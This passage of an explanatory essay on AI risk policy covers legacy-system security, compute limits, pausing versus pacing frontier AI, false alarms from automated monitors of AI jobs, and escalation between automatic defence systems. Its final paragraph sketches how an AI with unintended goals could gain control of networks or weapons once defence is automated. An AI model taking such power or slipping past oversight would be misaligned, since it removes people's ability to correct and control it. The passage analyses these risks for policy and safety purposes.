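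Securing old systems can be very slow. Miller cites the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Its designers assumed in 1989 that everyone using it could be trusted, and it has no built-in security. Switching it off to replace it would cut off the internet, so engineers keep adding partial fixes.

Limits on computing power could reduce how many copies of an AI can run and slow the training of stronger models. They would also leave defenders with less AI for their own protection, much as local herders lost their pasture when the Mamluks burned the grass. Limits would not remove models that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they put less weight on restricting access.

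Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or substantially slow the most advanced work. They would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In August, the AI Futures Project had published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation.

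Pausing and pacing are different policies. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most people who signed an open letter in favour of pacing still want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, but want to prevent an extreme acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine.

A slowdown would give institutions more time, but they could waste it, as the Rus princes wasted 14 years. A pause would be most useful if governments agreed beforehand on what to finish during it, such as better tests, protections for important systems and a way to check that other countries were also pausing.

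### When fast responses make things worse

Automatic systems will sometimes respond to attacks that are not happening. Suppose a monitor checks a million AI jobs a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand. It will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false.

A company can tolerate false alarms if each one pauses a single job for ten minutes while someone checks it, but not if each one shuts down a hospital's computers or launches a counter-attack. The fastest responses should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to undo. More drastic responses need a second source of evidence, and usually human review, even though this takes longer.

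The danger grows when two automatic systems respond to each other. If each response is 50% stronger than the move before it, the tenth is nearly 58 times as strong as the original incident. If each is 20% weaker, the tenth is about a tenth as strong. At one response a minute, the escalating dispute would be out of control in ten minutes, before most officials had heard of it.

Miller gives two historical warnings. In July 1914, mobilisation timetables made it harder for governments to back down. During the Cold War, the nuclear powers planned to launch missiles on warning of an attack, so a false warning could have destroyed both sides. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting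 off clouds had set off the warning, so an automatic response would have been faster than Petrov's but wrong.

Automating defence also adds to the handover that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a government lets an AI cut off networks or fire weapons because officials are too slow, an AI with unintended goals would no longer need to seize that power. A halt that can only briefly stop the defender's own systems carries much less of this risk. An opponent has little reason to treat it as an attack, and people can reverse it once they understand what happened.
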